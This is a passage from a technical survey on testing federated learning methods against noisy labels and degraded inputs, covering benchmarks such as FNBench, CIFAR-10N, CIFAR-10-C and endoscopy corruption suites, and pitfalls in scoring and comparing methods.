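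In the version with separate rates, a label can only flip to a class that the client already holds. Liang and colleagues justify this with the example of a dentist, who may confuse dental diseases but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer. *FedRG* uses the same rule. The rule concentrates symmetric noise in fewer classes. If a client holds three classes and 40% of labels are flipped, each wrong label is given to 20% of a class's examples, instead of 4.4% when labels can flip to any class. This may partly explain why accuracy fell from 33.0% to 17.3% in the last row, but the order of splitting and flipping also changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.0%, so the rule does not always make the test harder.

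The rule also may not reflect how real mistakes happen. A hospital that has never had a patient with a certain rare disease can still wrongly diagnose someone with it, but the rule excludes such errors. It also means that a client with only one class cannot have any wrong labels. Without the rule, every example that a client has recorded under a given class may be wrong. Tests with and without the rule are both worth running.

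### FNBench: noise rates that rise across clients

FNBench (Jiang et al.), a larger benchmark, compared 18 methods: three general ones including FedAvg, four robust aggregation rules, six noisy-label methods from centralized training, and five federated noisy-label methods. It simulated 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round, for 120 rounds on images and 60 on text, so the average client in an image experiment trained 12 times.

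The synthetic noise experiments used CIFAR-10, the similar but 100-class CIFAR-100, and AGNews, which contains news texts in four categories. The images were split among clients in three ways. Two splits used Dirichlet distributions with parameters of 1.0 and 0.5. The third involved sorting the images by class, cutting them into equal blocks, and giving each client 5 blocks of CIFAR-10 or 20 of CIFAR-100.

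Noise rates rise in a straight line from the first client to the last. For $N$ clients numbered from 1, this amounts to

$$\varepsilon_k=\varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{k-1}{N-1}.$$

The maximum noise rate is 0.4 for pair flips and mixed noise, and either 0.4 or 0.8 for symmetric noise. The average client has 20% wrong labels when the maximum is 0.4 and 40% when it is 0.8.

With a maximum of 0.4, no client has mostly wrong labels. With 0.8, more than half of a client's labels are wrong when $k-1$ is greater than 61.9, which gives clients 63 to 100, or 38 of the 100 (37 if the program divides by $N$ instead of $N-1$). If the server picks ten clients at random, such clients form a majority in about one round in eight. This matters for robust aggregation rules, which generally assume that faulty clients are a minority.

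Even these clients are of some use. The worst one has 80% symmetric noise, so with ten classes, 20% of the examples in each class still have the correct label, and each wrong label appears on only 8.9%. But if the 80% noise were pair flips, the wrong label would outnumber the correct one four to one.

The straight line is easy to reproduce and tests every method on a range of clients, but it doesn't match any known federation. Pati and colleagues found a different pattern among hospitals, with a group of careful clients and one very bad one. Clients with the same type of noise also make the same kind of mistake and differ only in how often they make it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge further limits in that they did not vary the share of clients taking part, left out damaged inputs, and scored every method on a fully clean test set, which a real federation may not have.

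### Human annotation errors

To test on human labeling errors as well as artificial flips, Jiang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Wei and colleagues made these datasets by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. The official labels are also available, so an experimenter can see which of the workers' labels disagree with them.

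Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and Wei and colleagues derived several sets of labels from their answers:

| Label set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three workers | 9.0% |
| One worker's answer per image (three such sets) | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| "Worst": a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% |

FNBench uses the "worst" set. A person really made each mistake in it, but its 40% error rate is more than twice that of a single worker. In CIFAR-100N, only one worker labelled each image, choosing among 100 classes, so its rate of 40.2% is a true human error rate, at least for tiny images and poorly paid workers.

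Human mistakes differ from random flips because people confuse things that look alike and prefer some labels to others. They swapped the labels for trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than those for other classes. Flips between unrelated classes were rare and spread fairly evenly, so the transition matrix looks like a mixture of pair flips and weak symmetric noise. People also chose "automobile" more readily than "truck", and in CIFAR-100N they used "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times, although each class has 500 images.

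Human labeling errors depend on the image as well as on its class. A transition matrix gives every deer the same chance of being labeled a horse, but a person is more likely to mislabel a blurred deer than a clear one. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and found that the pattern of wrong labels differed between groups. The three workers' errors also tended to fall on the same images. If their errors had been independent, about 44% of images would have had at least one wrong answer, but only 40% did.

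Some labels counted as errors correctly describe the image. For example, some CIFAR-100 images show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers often labeled them "man". For roughly 240 images in CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed on a label that contradicted the official one, and some of those official labels may be wrong.

Wei and colleagues measured how much these differences matter by generating artificial noise with the same average transition matrix as the human labels. In ordinary central training on the "worst" set, accuracy was 77.7% with the human labels and 86.7% with the artificial ones. The gap was 4.5 to 6.0 points for single workers' labels and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. It also varied between methods, and one method scored 1.6 points higher on the human "worst" labels than on the artificial ones. Artificial flips therefore tend to make a test on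 CIFAR-10 too easy and may change which method scores best.

In a federated test, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N don't reproduce differences in labelling habits between clients. Jiang and colleagues split the images among the clients and then replaced the official labels with the workers' labels, so every client's labels come from the same crowd of workers. In a real federation, one hospital's staff might regularly confuse two diseases that another hospital's staff tell apart.

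### Labels scraped from shopping sites

Clothing1M contains a million product photos from online shops in 14 categories. A program took the labels from the text around the photos, and many are wrong. Liang and Jiang and their colleagues use a figure of about 39.5%, while Wei and colleagues give 38%. Both numbers are estimates, because only a small part of the dataset has verified labels. An experimenter can score a model on the 10,000 test images with correct labels, but can't check whether a method found the wrong labels in most of the training images.

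FNBench divides the million photos at random into 100 equal parts, one per client. Five clients take part in each of 40 rounds, so the average client trains only twice. A random split into parts of 10,000 makes the clients almost identical, although Jiang and colleagues describe the data as naturally non-IID. About 95 of the 100 clients would fall within one percentage point of the overall noise rate, and their class mixes would be just as close. The test therefore covers realistic errors, but only among very similar clients. For one of their comparisons, Liang and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 64,000 photos and gave each client only five classes. This restores the differences in class mix, but not those in labelling.

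### The noise spectrum

In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a generator for this missing case. In their "noise spectrum", each client has its own rule for where labels flip. They used it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and brain scans with five types of bleeding, dividing each dataset among 20 clients.

The generator first draws a number $s_k$ between 0 and 1 for client $k$ and turns it into a number of targets $\ell_k$, meaning how many wrong classes each true class can flip to:

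$$s_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(0.5,\,0.5),\qquad \ell_k=\max\{1,\ \mathrm{round}((1-s_k)(C-1))\}.$$

This beta distribution favours values near 0 and 1, so many clients end up near one extreme or the other. For every class $c$, the client then gets its own random set of $\ell_k$ targets, and each flipped label moves to one of them with equal probability. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the client's noise rate, its transition matrix is

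$$T_k(j\mid c)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon_k & \text{if } j=c,\\ \varepsilon_k/\ell_k & \text{if } j \text{ is one of the targets for } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Flipping a class's labels to one target class gives pair flips, and spreading them over all $C-1$ other classes gives symmetric noise. A client with $s_k=0.4$ and ten classes has $(1-0.4)\times9=5.4$ targets, rounded to five. At 40% noise, each target receives 8% of the class's examples.

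Pooling the clients' data hides the rule by which each client mislabels. Suppose that three equally large clients each mislabel 40% of their cats, the first always as dogs, the second as frogs and the third as deer. In the pooled data, 60% of cats have the right label and 13.3% have each of the three wrong ones. The errors look random, although each client confuses cats with only one other class. If the server estimated a single transition matrix for the whole federation, it would be wrong for all three clients.

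The same thing happened in the actual CIFAR-10 test. At nine of the 20 clients, all the flipped labels of each true class went to a single wrong class. In the pooled data, the most common wrong class received only 33% of a class's flipped labels on average, and 8% on CIFAR-100.

It was partly luck that nine clients had a single target. With ten classes, the formula gives a client a single target about 27% of the time, or about five clients in 20 on average. With 100 classes the chance is only 8%, and the CIFAR-100 test had just one such client. The two tests contain rather different noise despite using the same formula, so anyone who runs the generator should report the values of $\ell_k$ it drew.

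Peng, Zeng and colleagues define client-specific noise as noise that differs between clients in both where labels flip and how often. But their experiments varied only where labels flip, because they set the noise rate to 40% at every client.

The generator also makes the errors of different clients unusually easy to average away. Each client draws its targets independently, so one client's mistakes seldom match another's. Real mistakes often match, because trucks look like automobiles to annotators everywhere. Peng, Zeng and colleagues checked this with a variant in which all clients chose their targets from one shared ranking for each class. They measured how often a federated model reproduced wrong labels that it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10 the rate rose from 4.7% to 11.2%, close to the 13.0% that they measured on the human labels of CIFAR-10N. A model trained with a noise-tolerant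 loss function and no other protection was 2.05 points less accurate with the shared ranking than with independent targets. On CIFAR-100, where most clients had many targets anyway, the drop was only 0.38 points.

### Combining the generators

It takes little work to fill some of these gaps. An experimenter can keep the targets of the noise spectrum and let $\varepsilon_k$ vary, either along FNBench's straight line or with one bad client among good ones. The correct label stays the most common one for each class at client $k$ as long as

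$$\varepsilon_k<\frac{\ell_k}{\ell_k+1}.$$

The limit on a client's share of wrong labels is 50% if they all go to one target class, 67% if they are split evenly between two, and 90% if they are split evenly among nine. Above its limit, a client trains the model on a wrong class more often than on the right one, so the experimenter should include such clients only on purpose. Running the test once with targets chosen independently for each client and once with the same targets for all clients shows how much a method depends on the clients' errors cancelling out.

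The resulting errors still have nothing to do with the image. To get realistic errors at different rates, an experimenter could give some clients the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, others a single worker's labels, and a few the "worst" set. Their noise rates would be about 9%, 18% and 40%, respectively, and the mistakes would be ones people really made. Because the mistakes would still reflect the habits of one crowd, this test complements the noise spectrum but cannot replace it.

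## Building a test with degraded inputs

To test a method on input corruption, most experimenters who work with images use the common-corruptions suite. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that imitate 15 common faults and applied them to photos from ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset. CIFAR-10-C is the edition for CIFAR-10. The faults fall into four families:

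| Family | Types | Some physical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, enlargement, file compression |

Each of the 15 types has five levels of severity, so every photo has 75 damaged versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra type per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before the test. Papers that count 19 types include these four.

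The same severity level can lower accuracy by different amounts depending on the type of corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, began to fall visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but at severity 4 under shot noise. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 because it changed the images too drastically. An experimenter can measure the effect of each corruption in advance by training a model on clean data and scoring it on every type and severity.

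An earlier version of the suite's paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so CIFAR-10-C is a poor guide to how a model will handle full-size medical images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the suite for testing only and advised against training on its corruptions, because a model that has already seen them will look more robust than it is. A federated experiment that uses the suite to corrupt training data has to depart from this advice. Its results show how much damage the bad data did, but not how well the model would perform on unfamiliar faults.

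### Three test designs

Federated papers use the suite in three ways, often under the same heading of "robustness to corruption".

| Where the damage is | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Training data of some clients | How much faulty clients harm the shared model |
| Test data only | How well a model trained on good images copes with bad ones |
| Training and test data, with a different corruption at each client | How well a model serves clients whose images differ |

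*FedAgain*, the kidney-stone experiment, damages some clients' training data and scores the model on clean images.

*FedSDWC* (2025) damages only the test images and compares 11 federated methods under 20 types of corruption. On CIFAR-100-C, FedAvg had a median accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 61.9% for the paper's own method. *DART* (2025) also scores federated methods on CIFAR-10-C, with ten clients. These scores are useful to a hospital that expects to use the model with a poor camera, but they don't measure the effect of training on that hospital's images.

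In *UniFed*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) gave each of 15 clients one type of corruption from CIFAR-10-C. They used 70% of each client's images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. FedAvg's accuracy averaged 73.8%, ranging from 55.4% at the worst client to 81.1% at the best. In a further experiment, they held back all the clients from one family of corruption, such as blur, and tested the model on them after training on the other three families, which is a better test of unfamiliar corruption.

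*Personalized Federated Learning via Gaussian Generative Modeling* (2026) instead gives each corruption to a pair of clients, so a client can benefit from another with the same corruption. It also varies the class mix.

The design of the test can change whether a method appears to help or hurt. For example, if a server ignores the client with the blurriest images, the model's score may improve on a clean test set but will probably fall on that client's own images.

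Tests with one corruption per client can leak test photos into the training data. CIFAR-10-C applies every corruption to the same 10,000 photos, so if 15 clients each hold all of these photos and split them independently, nearly every test photo will also appear in some other client's training data, with different damage. To prevent this, the experimenter should first split the original photos into training and test sets, then use the same split for every client.

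### The kidney-stone protocol

The protocol in *FedAgain* is easy to copy:

1. Divide the training images among 10 clients.
2. Choose one faulty client for the light scenario, three for the moderate one and four for the heavy one.
3. For each training image at a faulty client, pick one type of corruption at random. Apply it at severity 3 in the light scenario, 4 in the moderate one and 5 in the heavy one.
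4. Train for 10 rounds, with one pass over the local data in each round.
5. Score the shared model on clean test images.

FedAvg's average accuracy over seven sets of kidney-stone images was 75.3% in the light scenario, 69.6% in the moderate one and 68.1% in the heavy one. Because the number of faulty clients and the severity rise together, we can't tell from these scores which of the two lowered accuracy. Varying one at a time and including a clean run on the same split would be better. The paper does describe a fuller grid, with 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of clients faulty at each of the five severities.

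A more serious problem with the results is that the paper describes the corruption in three different ways. One passage describes damage to a randomly chosen share of each client's images, another describes damage to the data of a share of the clients, and the results section describes Byzantine clients that send corrupted updates. The paper also reports the same scores, 75.31% for FedAvg and 73.98% for the median rule, both for 10% faulty clients with evenly split data and for 30% faulty clients with specialised data. The protocol is worth reusing, but the scores are weak evidence of how much harm bad images do.

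The images are small patches cut from larger photos, and one dataset has 18,000 patches from only 366 photos. Anyone who reuses them should put all patches of one stone in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model may simply recognise the stone.

### Inverted images and reversed text

Older stress tests made a single drastic change to the data. Faulty clients trained on photographic negatives of handwritten characters or on reversed passages of Shakespeare. These tests are easy to reproduce, and they resemble damage that a preprocessing bug could cause.

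With a linear model, replacing the average with the geometric median, a robust aggregation rule, improved accuracy on the characters. With neural networks, the two rules did about equally well on both tasks. The likely reason is that a linear model scores an image $x$ by a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, and for the negative this becomes

$$w\cdot(1-x)=w\cdot 1-w\cdot x.$$

Because the first term is the same for every image, whatever raises the score of a normal image lowers the score of its negative. A neural network can learn to recognise both versions, so inverted images may harm it much less than swapped labels would.

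Reversed text is a different kind of test because reversal changes the correct answer as well as the input. The model has to predict the next character, which in reversed text is the one that came before in the original. The faulty clients are therefore training on a different task.

### How much plain averaging suffers

Mild damage may do no harm, as with the pixel noise in Scott and colleagues' experiment. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger damage to a single class.

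The researchers simulated 50 nodes without a central server. Each node trained a model on its own handwritten digits from MNIST, then averaged it with its neighbours' models, weighting each model by the size of its node's dataset. A few nodes had many neighbours, while most had only one or two. For comparison, the researchers also ran ordinary federated averaging with a server and trained a model centrally on all the data.

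A generative network altered some 9s to look more like 4s but left their label as "9". The share of altered 9s ranged from 10% to 90%. When the 4 had a weight of 0.5 in the altered image, the effect on the model was small. At 0.95, the altered images were practically 4s with the wrong label, so the results below are closer to the effects of label noise than to those of blur or poor lighting. The paper's text gives the 0.95 weight to the 4, but its formula gives it to the 9, so anyone reproducing the test should check that the altered images look like 4s.

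Sabella and colleagues distributed the altered 9s in two ways. In the first, they replaced all the 9s at as many nodes as necessary, starting with the best-connected. When 90% of the 9s were altered, 45 of the 50 nodes had only altered 9s. In the second, a single node received all the altered 9s, and the other 49 shared the unaltered 9s.

Overall accuracy in the decentralised network fell by at most 10 percentage points, even in the first arrangement. This figure understates the damage to two of the ten classes, which were the main ones affected. The table shows the F1 score for each of them with 90% of 9s altered. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

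| Training | Location of altered 9s | F1 for 4s, clean → altered | F1 for 9s, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One dataset | 0.991 → 0.837 | 0.980 → 0.831 |
| With a server | 45 nodes | 0.992 → 0.666 | 0.985 → 0.790 |
| With a server | One node | 0.986 → 0.952 | 0.976 → 0.929 |
| Decentralised | 45 nodes | 0.989 → 0.640 | 0.982 → 0.758 |
| Decentralised | One node | 0.986 → 0.927 | 0.976 → 0.886 |

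When 45 nodes had altered images, accuracy fell more on the 4s than on the 9s, even though none of the 4s had been altered. The model had learned to classify many 4s as 9s. A hospital with good images of one disease could be harmed in the same way by other hospitals' bad images of a similar disease.

Putting all the altered 9s on one node did far less harm than spreading them over 45 nodes. With a server, this is because the faulty node has little weight in the average. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images of each digit, so the faulty node would hold about 5,400 altered 9s and 1,080 other images, which gives it 11% of the weight. The other 49 nodes have only about 12 good 9s each, but together they have 89% of the weight. When 45 nodes have altered 9s, those nodes have 90% of the weight.

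In the decentralised network, the faulty node had more influence on some of its neighbours. A neighbour connected only to the faulty node would give that node's model about 86% of the weight. This may be why the decentralised scores were lower than those with a server. The neighbour then trained on its own good 9s again, which presumably undid some of the damage.

These results don't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues' theory about concentrated errors, because Sabella and colleagues compared one bad node with 45 bad nodes, not with a few bad records at every node.

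### Snow on an endoscope

*FedAgain* includes snow and frost among its corruptions and calls the weather types proxies for problems in real clinical images. Snow looks a little like floating stone dust, but no experiment has shown that a model's performance on one predicts its performance on the other. It may not, because even similar kinds of damage can affect a model differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a model for other types.

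Better sets of corruptions already exist for endoscopy. *EndoDepth* (Reyes-Amezcua, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) drops snow and frost but keeps fog, because an endoscope can mist up in the warmth of the body. It adds glare from wet tissue, lens distortion, and changes in colour and resolution. *FedAgain* has the same lead author, so this more suitable set was available to the kidney-stone researchers.

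Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data*, tested models that estimate the distance to tissue on images corrupted with effects including smoke from surgical burning and spatter from fluids. Blur and noise did the most harm and compression the least. Moderate extra brightness helped, reducing one model's relative error from 0.069 to 0.063. Both teams used 16 types of corruption at five severities and called the resulting dataset SCARED-C, but their lists of corruptions differ, so the name alone does not identify the test.

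Other kinds of medical image need different corruptions. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses speckle noise for ultrasound and motion artifacts for MRI and CT scans. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) provides suitable corruptions for 12 datasets across nine types of imaging. These suites mostly measure performance on corrupted test images, but an experimenter can apply the same corruptions to some clients' training data.

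All of this damage is simulated. If a federation has real rejected or poor-quality images, even a few dozen would help show whether the simulated ones look realistic. Clinicians can also say how severe the damage must be before they would discard an image, and a test of accidental faults needs few images more damaged than that.

### Faults that belong to one site

In the kidney-stone protocol, a faulty client's images have a random mixture of damage. If all 16 types are equally likely, each affects only about 6% of the client's images. By contrast, a real hospital with a scratched lens would have the same blur in the same place on every image. The random mixture may be less harmful than a consistent defect like this, because it resembles the varied distortions that engineers add to training images.

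Real faults also occur together. A weak light source makes an image dark, and the camera may then amplify the signal, which adds noise, or use a longer exposure, which adds motion blur. *Representation-driven Endoscopic Visual Embedding Alignment for Latent Generation* (2026) partly reproduces this by applying between one and five corruptions to each test image, but it draws each severity independently, so a very dark image is no more likely to be noisy than a bright one.

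For a more realistic test, the experimenter could give the faulty site a fixed corruption profile, such as darkness and sensor noise at severity 3 with occasional motion blur. The profile should apply to all images from one device, with small variations from image to image. If the site has two devices, only half of its images might be affected.

The fault may also be correlated with a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital with the weak light treats most of the patients with one type of kidney stone. The model could then learn to associate dark images with that type and make mistakes on dark images from other hospitals. A test can reveal this by combining an uneven class mix with a site-specific fault, then scoring the model on clean and dark images of every class.

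### Sensor streams, tables and speech

Sensor data now have a suite similar to the one for images. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, simulate eight faults in data on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. Severity runs from 0 to 1 for every fault:

| Fault | Effect at severity 1 |
|---|---|
| Drift | Readings shift by 0.75 standard deviations |
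| Attenuation | Swings shrink to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Random error of one standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading jumps by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Part of the record runs five times slower |
| Time compression | Part of the record runs ten times faster, then repeats its last value |
| Stuck sensor | One value repeats throughout |
| Missing data | Half of the record is absent |

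Most of the faults affect up to half of the sensors, while missing data affects all of them. The strongest settings are standard values for comparison and do not reflect how often faults occur in practice. Windmann and colleagues also provide seven other fault families, so a method can be trained on faults that are not in the test.

This suite is for centrally trained models. Windmann and colleagues damage only the past readings the model receives and leave the future values it must predict unchanged. At a real client, both often come from the same sensor, so a stuck sensor would also corrupt the training targets. A federated version of the test would therefore need to include wrong targets as well as damaged inputs.

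*FedCMAPSS* (2026), a federated benchmark for predicting how long engines will last, would be a natural place to add such faults. Its five tasks cover even, uneven and very scarce data, but it leaves testing robustness to outliers for future work.

Speech researchers have tested on recordings with background noise, such as traffic, wind and conversation, since at least 2000. A federated test could give each client its own background noise or a faulty microphone, but there is no standard set of such clients comparable to CIFAR-10-C.

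Tabular records seem to have no equally established test suite, and general-purpose noise is a poor substitute. For example, adding a small random error to every blood test would not reproduce the error from a hospital reporting glucose in different units, which makes all its values about 18 times too high or too low. A useful test for health records could combine unit errors, swapped columns and outdated default values with the differences in missing data found across the five intensive-care databases.

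## Scoring methods and comparing them fairly

The choice of score can change which method looks best in an experiment. Most papers score the shared model on a test set with correct labels. They use either accuracy, the share of test records the model gets right, or macro F1, the average F1 score across classes. The two are usually close when all classes are equally common. For example, FedAvg scored 69.1% accuracy and 68.9% macro F1 on CIFAR-10N in experiments by Peng, Zeng and colleagues.

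Overall accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a review of defences against malicious clients, shows this with a version of CIFAR-10 in which nine of the ten classes keep only a tenth of their training images. Overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 70.8% with balanced data, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was 52%. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48% with the imbalanced data and 42.7% with the balanced data, so the imbalance made training look safer, even though the per-class average on the imbalanced data had fallen to 27%. A federation that is looking for a rare disease should therefore report results for each class.

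### Accuracy lost to bad data

A common measure of robustness is the accuracy that a method loses when some of the data are bad:

$$L=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Both terms should come from the same method on the same split. Even then, a method can have a small loss because it had little accuracy to lose. In this invented example, ten hospitals train a model together, and the scores are percentages on correctly labelled test scans:

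| Method | Average, clean training data | Average, one faulty hospital | Loss | Worst hospital, one faulty hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain averaging) | 90 | 78 | 12 | 70 |
| B | 88 | 82 | 6 | 55 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 2 | 58 |

Method C loses the least accuracy when some of the data is bad, but it has the lowest average accuracy with or without bad data. A program that called every patient healthy would lose no accuracy, because its predictions don't depend on the training data. Method B has the highest average accuracy with bad data, but it ignores a hospital with unusual patients and performs poorly there. Plain averaging loses the most accuracy, but its accuracy at its worst-served hospital is higher than the equivalent figure for either alternative.

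*Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports a similar result. Eight clients learned to recognise handwritten characters from FEMNIST, and faulty clients added random noise to their models before sending them. Krum, a robust aggregation rule that keeps only one client's model in each round, had an accuracy of 68.6% with one faulty client and 70.1% with seven. Over the same range, FedAvg fell from 86.0% to 31.2%. FedAvg was more accurate than Krum when three or fewer clients were faulty, even though Krum looks far more robust judging by the change in accuracy.

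The starting point for the loss also matters. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, list an "accuracy decline" for each defence, but they subtract every method's score from the same clean run of FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps clients' models close to the shared one. Such a figure combines two things:

$$A_{\text{ref}}^{\text{clean}}-A_m^{\text{corrupted}}=\left(A_{\text{ref}}^{\text{clean}}-A_m^{\text{clean}}\right)+\left(A_m^{\text{clean}}-A_m^{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

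The first bracket is the accuracy lost by using method $m$ on clean data, and the second is the accuracy lost to corrupted data. On CIFAR-10, with wrong labels at 40% of clients, a variant of Krum had a total decline of 20.3 points. Without the variant's accuracy on clean data, a reader can't tell how much of that decline the wrong labels caused. Ranking methods by this decline gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so it adds no information.

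### The worst client

An average score does not show which clients a method works poorly for. In one FEMNIST experiment in *Decoding FL Defenses*, an attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

The lowest client score is a good summary for a few hospitals with large test sets, but with many small clients it mostly reflects chance. Suppose 300 phones each have 20 test images and the model is right 80% of the time on every phone. The chance that at least one phone scores 50% or less is still 54%. The average of the lowest-scoring tenth of phones is steadier, but chance lowers it too, so the experimenter should compare it with the same figure from a clean run. Both measures need correct test labels, because a good model would score very badly on a client with swapped labels.

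### Last rounds or best round

A model trained on wrong labels often improves at first, while it learns the patterns that most labels share, and then gets worse as it memorises individual errors. Its score therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it. Peng, Zeng and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. FedSO is their own method, and FedRG was the strongest competitor.

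| Method | Best 10 consecutive rounds | Last 10 of 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| FedRG | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| FedSO | 88.0% | 87.8% |

FedSO's lead over FedAvg is 15.1 points at the end of training but 7.7 when each method is measured at its best point in training. About half of the lead could therefore disappear if the operator knew when to stop FedAvg.

Average accuracy over the last rounds is a fairer main score than accuracy in the best round, because finding the best round requires correct labels that a federation may not have. The best round's accuracy is still worth reporting as an upper limit. Jiang and colleagues average the last ten rounds for most of FNBench but report the best test accuracy for Clothing1M, so the Clothing1M scores are inflated relative to the others.

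### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

*Decoding FL Defenses* examines 50 papers on defences and identifies six common weaknesses in their experiments:

| Weakness | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% use only MNIST | Attacks hardly affect MNIST, even with a weak defence |
| Even data | About 50% | False updates stand out more |
| Slow training algorithm | About 40% | Attackers have more rounds in which to do damage |
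| Narrow range of federations | Only 24% test many devices | Some defences can't work when clients rarely return |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | The defence never faces a serious opponent |
| Global accuracy only | Only 4% report individual clients | Failures at some clients disappear in the average |

The review then retests three defences. The first is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With 20% malicious clients and FedAvg training, it lost less than one point on MNIST, but the drop reached 50 points on CIFAR-10.

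FedRecover is a method for repairing a model after an attack by estimating the updates that honest training would have produced. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, compared with 92% for the original model. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were still 11 and 19 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

FLDetector removes clients whose updates don't fit their own history. It caught every malicious client on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, without removing any honest ones. On FEMNIST it missed every malicious client. The reviewers also designed an attack specifically against FLDetector, which then caught none of the malicious clients on MNIST with FedAvg training.

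Five of these weaknesses matter just as much in tests of accidental faults; the exception is the use of weak attacks. Random label flips simulate a determined attacker poorly, but they are a reasonable first way to simulate the mistakes of tired annotators. A defence that fails against a custom-built attack may still be useful in a hospital network where nobody is attacking.

### Tests that barely react

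*Decoding FL Defenses* recommends FEMNIST as one of the harder alternatives to MNIST. However, Konstantin and colleagues found that their FEMNIST model hardly reacted to some faults. They multiplied each parameter $\theta$ of a faulty client's model by a random factor:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta\left(1+\frac{s}{100}\,\varepsilon\right),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

At $s=50$, a typical parameter is off by half its value, but FEMNIST training remained stable even with three of the eight clients faulty. Training started to become unstable at around $s=120$. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, $s=1.5$ was enough to destabilise training.

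This 80-fold difference isn't due to the dataset alone. The FEMNIST tests used a small network with two convolutional layers, while the Camelyon17 tests used a much deeper one and data from hospitals whose images looked very different. Faults can also harm FEMNIST models. When faulty clients reversed the sign of their models, FedAvg's accuracy was 83.6% with one faulty client, 21.4% with three and 1.5% with four.

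Labelling a dataset as easy or hard therefore makes little sense without naming the model and the fault. A better check is to run plain FedAvg on the corrupted data first. If its score barely falls, the test can't show that any defence works, and the experimenter needs a stronger fault or a different task. Konstantin and colleagues chose their noise levels this way, using $s=120.5$ for FEMNIST and 1.5 for Camelyon17.

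### Artificial splits

How an experimenter divides the data can also create or hide differences between methods. *Decoding FL Defenses* compares a Dirichlet split with a scheme that sorts clients into groups, each with a dominant class. Clients within a group have almost identical data. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack lowered the trimmed mean's score by 9 points with the most uneven grouped split and by 27 with the most uneven Dirichlet split, though both splits could be called "highly non-IID".

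Dirichlet splits also miss some of the ways real clients differ. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a survey, points out that several of these differences tend to occur together. Clients may form distinct groups, a few may be very large while many are small, some may lack whole classes, and their data may carry traces of local equipment and routines. For example, the hospital with the oldest scanner may also be the smallest and treat the most advanced cancers, but a Dirichlet split of one pooled dataset doesn't create differences in equipment between clients.

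The way a dataset is split among clients can favour a method whose assumptions match the split. Peng, Zeng and colleagues assume that the data within each class have the same distribution at every client, and they note that this may not hold across hospitals. Their main experiments divide each CIFAR-10 class among clients at random, which makes the assumption true, so they can't show what happens when it is false. *FedAgain* nevertheless describes its Dirichlet split, with the usual parameter of 0.5, as a realistic assessment for hospitals.

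The survey recommends splitting data along natural boundaries, such as hospitals or individual writers, for the main results and using artificial splits for controlled comparisons. It also advises reporting measures of how much the clients differ. If only a central dataset is available, an experimenter can fit a statistical model to the class mixes observed in a live federation and draw simulated clients from that model.

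### Opposite results on CIFAR-10N

Two papers tested several of the same methods on CIFAR-10N with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and got nearly opposite rankings. FedNoRo and FedELC are federated noisy-label methods that look for clients with unreliable labels. The table gives F1 scores in per cent:

| Method | FNBench (Jiang and colleagues) | FedSO paper (Peng, Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
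| FedELC | 82.30 | 69.97 |
| FedNoRo | 81.41 | 65.24 |
| FedProx | 79.23 | 67.10 |
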